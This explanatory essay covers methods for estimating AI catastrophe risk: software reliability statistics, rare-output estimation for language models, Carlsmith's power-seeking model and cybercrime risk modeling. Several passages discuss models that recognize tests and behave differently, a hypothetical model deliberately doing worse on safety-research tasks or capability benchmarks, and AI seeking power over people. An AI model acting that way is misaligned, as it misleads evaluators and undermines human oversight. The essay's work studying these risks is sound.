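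The figure of 3.7 in a million also applies only to the next demand. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive a formula for the lowest probability that a program will survive any given number of future demands, across all priors consistent with the assessor's beliefs. They stress that the method's conservatism is "relative, not absolute", because the worst prior for one question may not be the worst for another.

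In the example above, after 1,000 clean demands, the worst-case chance of at least one failure is about 0.25% over the next 1,000 demands and 0.99% over the next million. The second figure is almost the same as the original 1% because a fault that appears once in 150,000 demands would probably have escaped the tests but would almost certainly appear within a million demands. The tests therefore provide strong reassurance about the immediate future but very little about a long life in service.

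### How aircraft enter service

Aviation may manage with so few tests by building confidence in stages. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) point out that one type of aircraft might make between 100 million and a billion flights, but only about 1,000 before certification. They suggest that regulators initially need enough confidence only for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than for the type's whole lifetime. In a process they call bootstrapping, those months add to the record, which then supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months, and so on.

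Bootstrapping leaves most of the risk in the early flights. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) uses the same arithmetic as the argument-failure formula. If a claimed failure probability of one in a billion per flight has a 99% chance of being right, and the true figure could be as high as one in 1,000 if the claim is wrong, the upper bound on the risk is about one in 100,000, 10,000 times the claimed figure. Accident-free flights lower the bound slowly. With 80% confidence in a claim of one in 100,000, it takes about 1,000 such flights to bring the bound down to one in 10,000.

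One of their examples of a badly wrong safety claim concerns the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner that had been in service for decades. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor readings. Regulators grounded the fleet and Boeing changed the software. The losses were terrible but limited to two aircraft, and other people could correct the error.

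### When failures come in clusters

The calculations so far assume that tests are independent, so that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Real failures often cluster. An aircraft's computer may receive a long series of difficult inputs during a storm, or one error may corrupt the program's memory and cause others. Suppose a program fails on 1% of demands. If the failures are independent, it has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. Now suppose that each failure has a 99% chance of being followed by another. The program still fails on 1% of demands overall, but its failures come in long runs separated by much longer periods of success. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is then about 90%.

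Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to tests whose results may be correlated. The assessor states how likely successive results are to be correlated, and the method again finds the worst prior. In an example using a nuclear protection system, they found that assuming independence could make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

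A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), shows that an assessor who starts with too little confidence may eventually become less confident as successful tests accumulate. A reliable program would be expected to produce a very long clean record, but an unreliable one whose failures cluster could produce one too. In some cases an assessor should be more confident after seeing a few failures than after seeing none, since isolated failures are evidence against clustering. Assuming that tests are independent does lead to cautious conclusions in some situations, but assessors need some evidence for independence beyond the absence of failures.

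### A first failure that could be final

Even with an allowance for clustering, test results are useful only if the tests resemble actual use, the system stays the same, someone reliably notices each failure and a failure during testing is survivable. Engineers can come fairly close to meeting these conditions for flight software. They can connect a flight computer to a simulator and send it the signals it would receive in the air. They can repeat this as often as necessary, because a failure crashes only a simulated aircraft.

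A realistic test of a superintelligence could be dangerous. To make failure harmless, testers must deny the system the access it would need to cause a catastrophe, but that access may be what matters most in actual use. A model that recognizes tests could also behave differently in them. The mathematics cannot correct for such differences, because it depends on the tests being a random sample of the demands the system will meet later.

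Evidence of safety in one setting can also raise confidence in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to an autonomous vehicle that moves to new operating conditions, where the assessor has some confidence that it will be no less safe. In a numerical example, the vehicle has handled 200 scenarios in the new conditions without a failure, and adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises the assessor's confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. Further evidence from the old conditions adds very little, because the assessor's prior beliefs limit how much it can raise confidence. Testers of a superintelligence would need a similar argument that it will be no more dangerous with greater access, which is a large part of what people dispute.

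Littlewood and Strigini warned that repairing a program can introduce a fault worse than the one removed, and that running the repaired program for a long time again seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it. AI developers change their systems far more than a repair does when they train a new model. If the new model is also more capable, it may be able to cause harm that its predecessor could not, so the older model's clean record provides little evidence about the risk of that harm.

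Failures are hard to notice even in vehicles. If an automatic monitor brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented an accident or may have been unnecessary. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that count such a monitor's failures but don't record whether each was a missed danger or a false alarm. Assessors who tried to use these logs cautiously could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. An AI catastrophe would be hard to miss, but testers might overlook or misclassify the smaller failures that could have warned of it.

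The requirement that failure be survivable is the hardest to meet, because every realistic test exposes people to the danger it is meant to measure. In the worked example, 1,000 demands without a failure reduced the expected failure probability from one in 100 to 3.7 in a million. But if any failure would be final, the chance of catastrophe during those tests, judged before they begin, is up to 1%. Passing them would lower the estimated risk only for later demands. Similarly, a system that fails on average once in a billion hours has a 95% chance of failing during three billion hours of tests.

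Bootstrapping has the same difficulty. It protects the public because an early failure destroys one aircraft and regulators can ground the rest. Starting with a few copies of a superintelligence would limit the damage only if one copy could not cause a catastrophe alone. People who expect AI failures to begin small can reasonably hope for similar warnings. Airlines learn from near misses as well as accidents, and minor AI failures would be useful evidence if they had the same causes as catastrophic ones. But the absence of minor failures would not be reassuring if a catastrophe could happen without any minor failures before it.

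If no realistic test is survivable, only the table's pre-testing column applies. Someone who is 99% confident that a superintelligence would never cause a catastrophe, and can say nothing about the remaining 1%, has a worst-case probability of 1% on first use, which rises to 10% if they are only 90% confident. An assessor with good reasons to think that even a flawed system would rarely cause a catastrophe could justify a lower probability, but those reasons would also have to come from something other than a record of realistic use.

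## Language models: estimating behaviour too rare to observe

A language model produces text in response to a prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers can run a model billions of times in a laboratory, where a bad answer harms nobody. They can therefore estimate the probability of a very rare output from a small sample, then run the model often enough to check the estimate, which was not possible for flight software.

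Such estimates are useful to developers because safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). A harmful answer with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing would almost certainly not appear in 1,000 tests, but it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

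Let p(x) be the probability that a user sends prompt x. The quantity to estimate is

P(bad output) = Σ p(x) × P(bad output | x),

summed over all possible prompts. Chance enters twice, because prompts vary and because most models choose their words partly at random. Direct sampling is of little use when the total is very small, since n runs without a bad output support a bound of only about 3/n.

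*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced a test that later researchers have reused. Wu and Hilton removed the second source of chance by always taking the model's top-ranked token, and they defined the rare output as one particular token. They used three tiny models, with one, two and four layers of computation, and eight artificial kinds of prompt, such as random fragments of Python code or Spanish. For each combination, they ran the model on about 4.3 billion random prompts and counted how often each token appeared. They then chose up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was allowed about 65,000 runs, too few to expect any given one of these tokens to appear even once.

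### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. In an invented example, 1,000 of a million equally likely arithmetic problems contain the fraction 2/7. A model gets ten of those 1,000 wrong and every other problem right, so its failure rate is one in 100,000. A random sample of 1,000 problems would have a 99% chance of containing no failures.

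Now suppose a tester draws 1,000 problems but takes half of them from the group containing 2/7. About 1% of these 500 fail, which makes five failures. Each problem in the group had 500 times its usual chance of selection, so each failure counts as only 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is

5 × (1/500) / 1,000 = 0.00001,

which is correct. A tester using direct sampling would need about 500,000 problems to find five failures.

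In general, a tester who draws prompts from a distribution q instead of the real distribution p gives each failing prompt x a weight of p(x)/q(x). The estimate is then right on average, provided that q gives some chance to every prompt that could fail, but any one estimate can still be wrong. Suppose the model also fails on ten problems scattered among those without 2/7, which doubles its true failure rate. The tester's other 500 draws have a 99.5% chance of missing all ten. If they do, the estimate will be about half the true rate, and the tester won't be able to detect the error from the sample.

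Real failures can be just as concentrated. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took templates for school math problems, varied the names and numbers to get about 100,000 versions of each, and ran small models on every version. On one template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers came from problems containing the fraction 2/7. Checked against the full results, importance sampling reached a standard error of about 1% of the failure rate with up to 156 times fewer runs than random sampling, though in one other case the reduction was less than fourfold. Kim and colleagues excluded model-template pairs with too few failures to measure. Their method also relies on failures already found to determine where to sample, so it cannot start without any.

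Failures are harder to find when they have no obvious common feature. Wu and Hilton calculated how changing each token of a prompt would affect the target token's ranking, and used this to steer the sampling. On the four-layer model, the better of their two versions was typically off by a factor of about 5 (the root-mean-square error on a logarithmic scale), compared with 14 for a method that gives every token the same estimate. The typical error ranged from a factor of about 3 on one kind of prompt to more than 10 on another. These figures make the methods look more accurate than they would be in a real application, because before scoring each method, Wu and Hilton adjusted its estimates using a curve fitted to the true values of other tokens, which would be unknown.

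Some rare outputs come from prompts that nobody can find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but estimating the code's probability is easy because the codes can be treated as random. They therefore tried a method that needs no example of the rare output. They recorded a model's internal activity on about 65,000 prompts, split each record into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. Their estimate is the share of these 4 billion artificial records that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, as engineers once assumed about failures of backup pumps, and its typical error on the four-layer model was a factor of about 9.

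Angell and colleagues studied the other source of chance, the randomness in a model's answers to a fixed prompt. They used importance sampling: they sampled answers from an altered, less safe version of each model, then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it. To check the results, they also took 10,000 samples per request directly from the original model. Importance sampling gave matching estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

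The check was rough. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with a true probability between about 0.05% and 0.18%, and the comparison excluded requests that produced no harmful answers. One of Angell and colleagues' estimates is five in a trillion, far too low for 10,000 samples to confirm.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) faced the same limit when they estimated how often a small model that writes children's stories would produce extremely hard-to-read text. Their estimates reached probabilities orders of magnitude below anything visible in 4.2 million direct samples. At those probabilities, they could only compare each estimate with one from half as many steps. Some of the rarest estimates changed by nearly their full value, so the researchers claim only that these are probably of the right order of magnitude.

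### Splitting

Splitting reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Suppose the event is a score above some high level L₃. The tester picks lower levels L₁ and L₂ on the way and uses the identity

P(score > L₃) = P(score > L₁) × P(score > L₂ | score > L₁) × P(score > L₃ | score > L₂).

Each factor in splitting is the probability that a sample passes one level given that it passed the level before, so the method does not assume that these steps are independent.

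If one sample in ten passes each level, nine levels lead to an event with a probability of one in a billion. The tester starts with 1,000 random samples and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. The tester then copies these and makes small random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that takes a score back below the first level, until there are 1,000 samples above it. The process then repeats for the next level. If all the samples were independent, 9,000 of them would estimate the probability with a standard error of about 30%. Direct sampling would need about 12 billion samples to do as well. Altered copies of the same sample are not independent, so the real error is larger.

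Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied splitting to commercial models that outsiders can study only by sending prompts and reading the replies. They estimated how often a random prompt would set off a runaway answer of at least 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the intermediate levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and one sample in ten passed each. About 33.5% of the samples beyond the last of these levels reached 20,000, so

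P = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.00034,

or about one in 3,000, from 3,700 runs. To check the method, they ran it five times on each of four combinations of model, prompts and behavior. The average fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling every time. They limit their claims about accuracy to the range of probabilities in those four comparisons.

Much rarer events have proved harder to estimate. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's tokens, making the small random changes to the model's internal activity instead of to the prompt. When they repeated the estimates for a set of tokens that included some of the method's worst failures, runs on the same token typically agreed to within about 25%. But the errors varied from token to token, with a standard deviation between a factor of 5 and a factor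 of more than 1,000, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. Agreement between repeated runs was therefore almost no evidence that an estimate was right. The errors arise partly because the method samples from a curve fitted to the model's internal activity, and some of those samples may not correspond to any real text.

The best method also depended on the scoring rule. Under a rule that penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting scored 27.6 on the four-layer model and Wu and Hilton's recombination method scored 47.0 (lower is better). Under a rule that penalizes underestimates more heavily, splitting scored 4,547 and recombination 857, because recombination tends to overestimate. Both rules are proper, but the second suits someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system, who would lose more from false reassurance than from a false alarm. Importance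 sampling did worse than both methods under both rules, largely because it often returned an estimate of exactly zero.

Even the true values in this test are uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Parulekar and Liu note that this leaves a standard error of about 48%.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, used it and the results of a small test to forecast how bad the worst prompt in a large deployment would be.

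They first measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. This can be measurable even for a prompt that has never produced a bad answer, because researchers with access to the model can calculate how likely it is to output a given sentence. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Under fairly general conditions, the extreme tail of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape for which

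−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k).

They choose C and k to fit the ten worst prompts in the test, then use the formula to calculate Q(n) for a much larger n.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 is above 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Under the formula, it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.25 for one prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7 for one in 100,000. The forecast elicitation probability for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore about 2%, twenty times the 10⁻³ level reached in the test.

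In their main check, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The unwanted behavior was one fixed harmful sentence, so they could calculate its probability for every prompt. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test prompts, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their extreme value method.

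Forecasts of more common behaviour were more accurate. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly to see how often its answers contained a key piece of harmful information, and the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. They also gave a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points when no test prompt had made the bad choice the more likely one.

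The largest deployment in these checks was about a thousand times the size of the test, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would cost too much. Jones and colleagues expect the same formula to work for billions of prompts. It could fail if the model responds differently to a rare type of prompt, such as a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. A test on ten ordinary prompts can't show how the model would respond to a jailbreak that hasn't been invented yet.

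Researchers can also check estimates from importance sampling and splitting only where measuring the answer directly is feasible, and the estimates that matter most are for events too rare to measure this way. Accurate estimates for measurable events are some reason to trust estimates for slightly rarer ones, but errors can grow as events become rarer. Parulekar and Liu found that the recombination method overestimated most for the rarest tokens.

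### How much the prompts matter

Every estimate also depends on which prompts the tester uses. Eshra and colleagues generated random prompts from the vocabulary of a small language model, then repeated some of their estimates with prompts from a different model. Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more effective. The table gives some of the larger changes.

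| Model and behavior | What changed | First estimate | Second estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B, runaway answers | Source of random prompts | 54.5% | 0.93% | Eshra and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-27B, extreme repetition | Source of random prompts | 5.0% | 0.09% | Eshra and colleagues |
| Phi-4, harmful answer to one request | Wording (worst of 25) | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% | Angell and colleagues |
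| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answer to the same request | Wording (worst of 25) | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% | Angell and colleagues |

The rewordings kept nearly the same meaning, so a tester who had tried only the original request would have had no reason to expect such a change. Eshra and colleagues describe their figures as controlled comparisons, not estimates of how often the behavior happens in actual use. Neither source of prompts consistently gave the higher figure, so testers cannot be cautious simply by choosing one.

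Developers can reduce this problem by testing on prompts that real users have sent. But people find new uses for a model as it improves, and attackers adapt their prompts to it. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts against such changes. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to accurately forecast the worst cases among the other 70%. But they divided the rewordings at random, so most of the original requests would have had versions in both groups. This makes it a weak test of how the method handles unfamiliar requests.

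### What the tester has to specify

A tester must also recognize bad outputs. This is easy for a single token or a 20,000-token answer, but Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviour people worry about is more likely to involve long passages of text or actions in the outside world. Angell and colleagues used another language model to judge which answers were harmful, and such judgments are sometimes wrong. Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe this way would require a test that identifies a catastrophic output before it has any effect.

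Splitting also requires a score that rises gradually. Answer length works well because an answer of 8,000 tokens is partway to one of 20,000. It is unclear what would count as partway to a catastrophe.

Each estimate applies only to the model that produced it. When Eshra and colleagues gave ten models prompts from the same source, the estimated probability of a runaway answer ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The only checks against known probabilities as low as one in a billion used models with at most four layers, which are tiny by current standards. No one can sample a superintelligence before it is built, so its developers would have to assume that results from earlier models carry over to it.

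Even with the right model, tests may mislead if the model can tell it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Suppose a model behaves badly on 1% of real prompts but never on prompts it recognizes as tests, and that it mistakes only one test prompt in a billion for a real one. The probability of bad behavior on a test prompt is then one in 100 billion. A perfect estimation method would give that figure, but the rate in actual use would be a billion times higher.

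As a partial remedy, Wu and Hilton suggest testing a model on a distribution of prompts broad enough to give some probability, however small, to anything the model could encounter in use. If a model would behave badly only outside tests, its probability of behaving badly on this distribution would be tiny but not zero, and a good enough method could detect it. The definition of bad behavior would have to be very strict, because otherwise harmless accidents would dominate the estimate. The method would also have to be accurate at probabilities far lower than any researchers have checked.

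A model's behavior could also depend on how a task is described, even when nothing about the task looks like a test. Suppose a model did worse work on a coding task whenever the instructions presented it as safety research. A tester who used only one description would misjudge how often the model did poor work under the other. If the model's predecessor had worked equally well under both descriptions, tests of the predecessor would not have revealed the problem.

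## Models that multiply the steps to an AI catastrophe

Researchers can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by listing the steps that would lead to it, estimating the probability of each and multiplying. Reactor engineers do much the same with event trees, but they can count how often pumps and valves fail, whereas nobody can sample the outputs of a superintelligence. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) presents the best-known model of this kind for AI. Carlsmith published it while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation.

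Carlsmith considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. A system can meet this description without being superintelligent. He estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. He thought a permanent and unintended loss of human power to AI would very probably qualify, even without extinction.

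### Six premises and their product

The model has six premises, all about what will happen by 2070. Carlsmith chose that date partly because many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims were right.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
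| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

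Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the multiplication is valid even if the steps depend on one another:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5).

The inputs are Carlsmith's judgments. His 65% for the first premise came from his forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy. He found the third premise hard to think about. Developers search for systems that perform well without directly controlling the systems' objectives, which makes safe ones difficult to build, but ordinary testing might also expose most of the dangerous ones before deployment. For the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas and very far from the end of human control. He said he had not thought much about the sixth.

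In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the six premises. Time alone could account for a change of that size, because anyone who already accepts the first two premises multiplies only the last four and gets 9.9%, even if their view of how dangerous the systems would be hasn't changed.

Events will settle some of the premises long before 2070. If affordable systems of this kind appear, that will favor a forecaster who gave the first premise 65% over one who gave it 10%. But it will be little evidence of who was right about the later premises, where most of the disagreement about danger lies. People could dispute how to score even the early premises, because Carlsmith did not think he had worded them precisely enough for a prediction market.

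### How far the product moves

Changing one input by ten percentage points has a modest effect. The product is most sensitive to the third and fifth premises, and lowering either from 40% to 30% gives 3.9%, while raising it to 50% gives 6.4%. Changing several inputs in the same direction has a much larger effect. If the first five all fall by ten points, the product is 1.8%, and if they all rise by ten points, it is 12%. Raising each of the five by eight points is enough to double Carlsmith's original figure, and few people could say with confidence whether a step like the third has a probability of 40% or 48%.

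Carlsmith ran a similar test with the lowest and highest values he found plausible, and got a range from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind that day. For this reason he put little weight on the numbers. He still published them because a phrase such as "significant risk" would have made it harder for others to see where they disagreed with him. Ten reviewers later gave their own probabilities for the same premises.

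### Too many steps, or too few

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has called one misuse of such models the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any single step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to push the product down. Someone who gives every step 80% will reach 51% with three steps, 26% with six and 7% with twelve, even though the event is the same.

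The same habit can also inflate an estimate. Some people think survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. If they divide survival into six steps and give each an 80% chance, they will put survival at 26% and catastrophe at 74%. Dividing catastrophe into six steps with the same chances would put it at 26%, so the choice of which outcome to divide nearly triples the estimated risk.

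Carlsmith acknowledged the danger but replied that a model with few steps can hide how much has to happen, and that some events really do have many requirements. He also rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Two more versions listed the ways things could go well, and both implied a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. This agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps did not matter, because Carlsmith produced all four versions while trying to keep them consistent, and he noted that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

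A related worry is that people do not fully imagine the earlier steps coming true before they estimate the later ones. Suppose it is equally likely that AI systems are hard to control or easy to control. If they are hard to control, each of three dangerous steps has an 80% chance of happening, and if they are easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 45% chance overall, and multiplying 45% by itself three times gives 9%. The correct answer is

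(0.5 × 0.8³) + (0.5 × 0.1³) ≈ 26%.

If the first step has happened, the systems are probably hard to control, so the probability should be 72% for the second step and 79% for the third. Leaving both at 45% treats the steps as independent, the same mistake an engineer makes by ignoring a flood that can disable two pumps at once.

This kind of error can also make the product too high. A trillion-dollar disaster would be evidence that AI is hard to control, but it would also frighten governments. Carlsmith thought it might lead to recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans on some systems, which would make the next step less likely. An estimator who gave too little weight to that response would overestimate the risk.

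The model also leaves out some routes to disaster. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. A system that lacked one of the three properties might still seek power. Carlsmith therefore described the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and said he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He did not count catastrophes in which people use obedient AI systems to do harm. Reactor risk estimates were also too low because they left out accident paths, but engineers learned of some of those paths from accidents.

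Carlsmith also worried that his estimate might be too high. His scenario was "a very specific way things could go", and he thought that such visions of the future generally turn out to be wrong. Most of the people he discussed the subject with had also come to it because they were worried about it. He tried to adjust his probabilities for both problems, but there is no record from which to calculate how large the adjustment should be.

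### Why averages and best guesses disagree

In 2022 a health economist used a model like Carlsmith's to argue that most people who worried about AI were overestimating the risk. The economist asked 42 people from online communities interested in the subject to estimate the probability of each step, assuming that advanced AI is invented and without the 2070 deadline. Multiplying the average answer for each step gave an 18.7% risk that an out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe. The economist then had a computer repeatedly pick one person's answer at random for each step and multiply the answers together, and 5,000 repetitions gave a headline result of 1.6%.

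Both figures used the geometric mean of the odds as their average. Calculating it means converting each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root for n answers and converting the result back to a probability. The economist averaged before multiplying to get the first figure and after multiplying to get the second. In an average of the answers to a single step, those near 100% pull the result up as strongly as those near zero pull it down. But when the steps are multiplied, one answer of 1% keeps the product below 1% even if every other answer is 99%.

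A smaller example shows the effect. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and half the respondents give each step 10% while the other half give it 90%. Picking an answer for each step at random produces four equally likely products: 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their ordinary average is 25%, which equals the product of the average answers for the two steps, 50% by 50%. The geometric mean of the odds is only about 12.5%, and the median is 9%.

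The ordinary average is unaffected by the order because, for independent quantities X and Y,

average of (X × Y) = (average of X) × (average of Y).

The survey results fit this rule closely. The ordinary average of the 5,000 products was 9.65%, and multiplying the ordinary averages for each step gave 9.74%, so allowing for uncertainty barely changed the ordinary average. A typical product was low because most combinations included at least one low answer. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% of them were 50% or higher.

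The ordinary average is the right choice for a single credence because it weights each possible risk by its probability. Taken at face value, the 5% of combinations with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points alone, so the total cannot be 1.6%. The geometric mean is easier to justify for pooling several people's forecasts of the same event, but here the computer had mixed different people's answers into new forecasts.

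Mixing answers from different respondents also matters because a person who is optimistic about one step is often optimistic about the others. Among the probabilities given by Carlsmith's reviewers, two of the three lowest came from one person. Random picking breaks up these patterns and so produces fewer extreme results. In the two-step example, if each respondent gives the same answer to both steps, the only products are 1% and 81%, and the average product is 41% instead of 25%. When the economist kept each respondent's answers together, the ordinary average rose from 9.65% to 17.3% and the geometric average from 1.6% to 2.3%.

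The economist cared more about the shape of the results than the headline, and this part of the argument is stronger. Suppose a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, on average, because a careless electrician may have wired it. The owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to replace all of it or none. Similarly, if the risk from AI is either very low or very high, research that shows which may be more useful than a better average. But the spread in the survey measured how much 42 people disagreed, and the true risk may lie outside it.

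### Risk models for cybercrime

More recent models begin with harms for which some records exist. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), from the organization SaferAI, set out a method that they had tested mainly on cybercrime. For each type of attack, they calculate

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success.

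In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The total loss is $100 million a year. If AI raises these four inputs to 120 groups, 15 attempts, 3% and $6 million, the total rises to $324 million, although no input has risen by more than half.

To build a model, the researchers first choose a scenario by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. Their lists allowed 560 combinations, which they narrowed down using past cases and plausibility. They divide the chosen attack into steps and estimate each input as it would be without AI, relying heavily on incident reports and historical rates. To check this stage, they secretly replaced three of twelve probabilities with false ones before showing them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they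 tested only one expert, and planted errors may be easier to spot than the researchers' own mistakes.

The next stage links the inputs to AI abilities. For each input, the researchers choose a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks, and rank the tasks by difficulty. They then ask specialists, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware if a given task were the hardest its AI could reliably solve. Repeating the question for about five tasks produces a curve that relates test results to risk. A new AI model's score determines where it falls on the curve.

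One such model can take specialists up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried simulated experts. They had a language model write profiles of five cybersecurity professionals, including one who specialized in staging attacks to test a company's defenses. A language model then took on each role, inferred the abilities of a system that could solve the task, gave an estimate and checked it for signs of overconfidence or underconfidence. The researchers averaged the five answers.

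The simulated experts gave higher risks for harder tasks and adjusted their estimates sensibly when the researchers changed the strength of the attackers or defenders. Their estimates closely followed the trend from one of two groups of human experts. When they judged the same AI systems from scores on two similar benchmarks, their results differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. These tests show that the answers are coherent, which is some evidence of quality, but the five experts are all roles played by a language model and may share its mistakes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

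Finally, a computer draws a full set of inputs thousands of times, using a single expert's values each time, to produce a range of possible damage. This keeps an optimist's answers together, whereas the economist combined answers at random.

The researchers list several simplifications. They assign zero probability to any path to success that they did not model. They do not increase the number of attackers as the chance of success rises, although easier attacks would probably attract more criminals. The ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, so they probably understate the risk where a few attacks cause most of the harm. All the estimates also depend on tests of what an AI system can do. If a system deliberately performed badly on them, every input based on its scores would be too low.

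Even so, people can check some of the results. One model predicts that double-extortion ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and also threaten to publish them, will rise substantially once AI systems reach top scores on a benchmark called BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security firms to see. Its absence would count against the model, but a rise could have causes other than AI, because criminals' methods and AI abilities are both changing quickly. The researchers also hope to publish predictions before controlled studies that compare people's performance with and without AI help.

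### Asking insurers to price invented disasters

A model can only multiply steps that someone has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard this as the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic harm from AI. They divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has yet imagined. Analysts who rely on past events consider only the first group, and the paper calls this the Lucretius problem.

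They propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible disasters and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats. Each round identifies some disasters that no one had imagined before. It can also lower estimates, because a vague fear may look much less likely once someone spells out how it would happen. In the researchers' mathematical model, this process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than past events alone, under what they consider reasonable assumptions about its costs. They have not shown that real underwriters would do as well.

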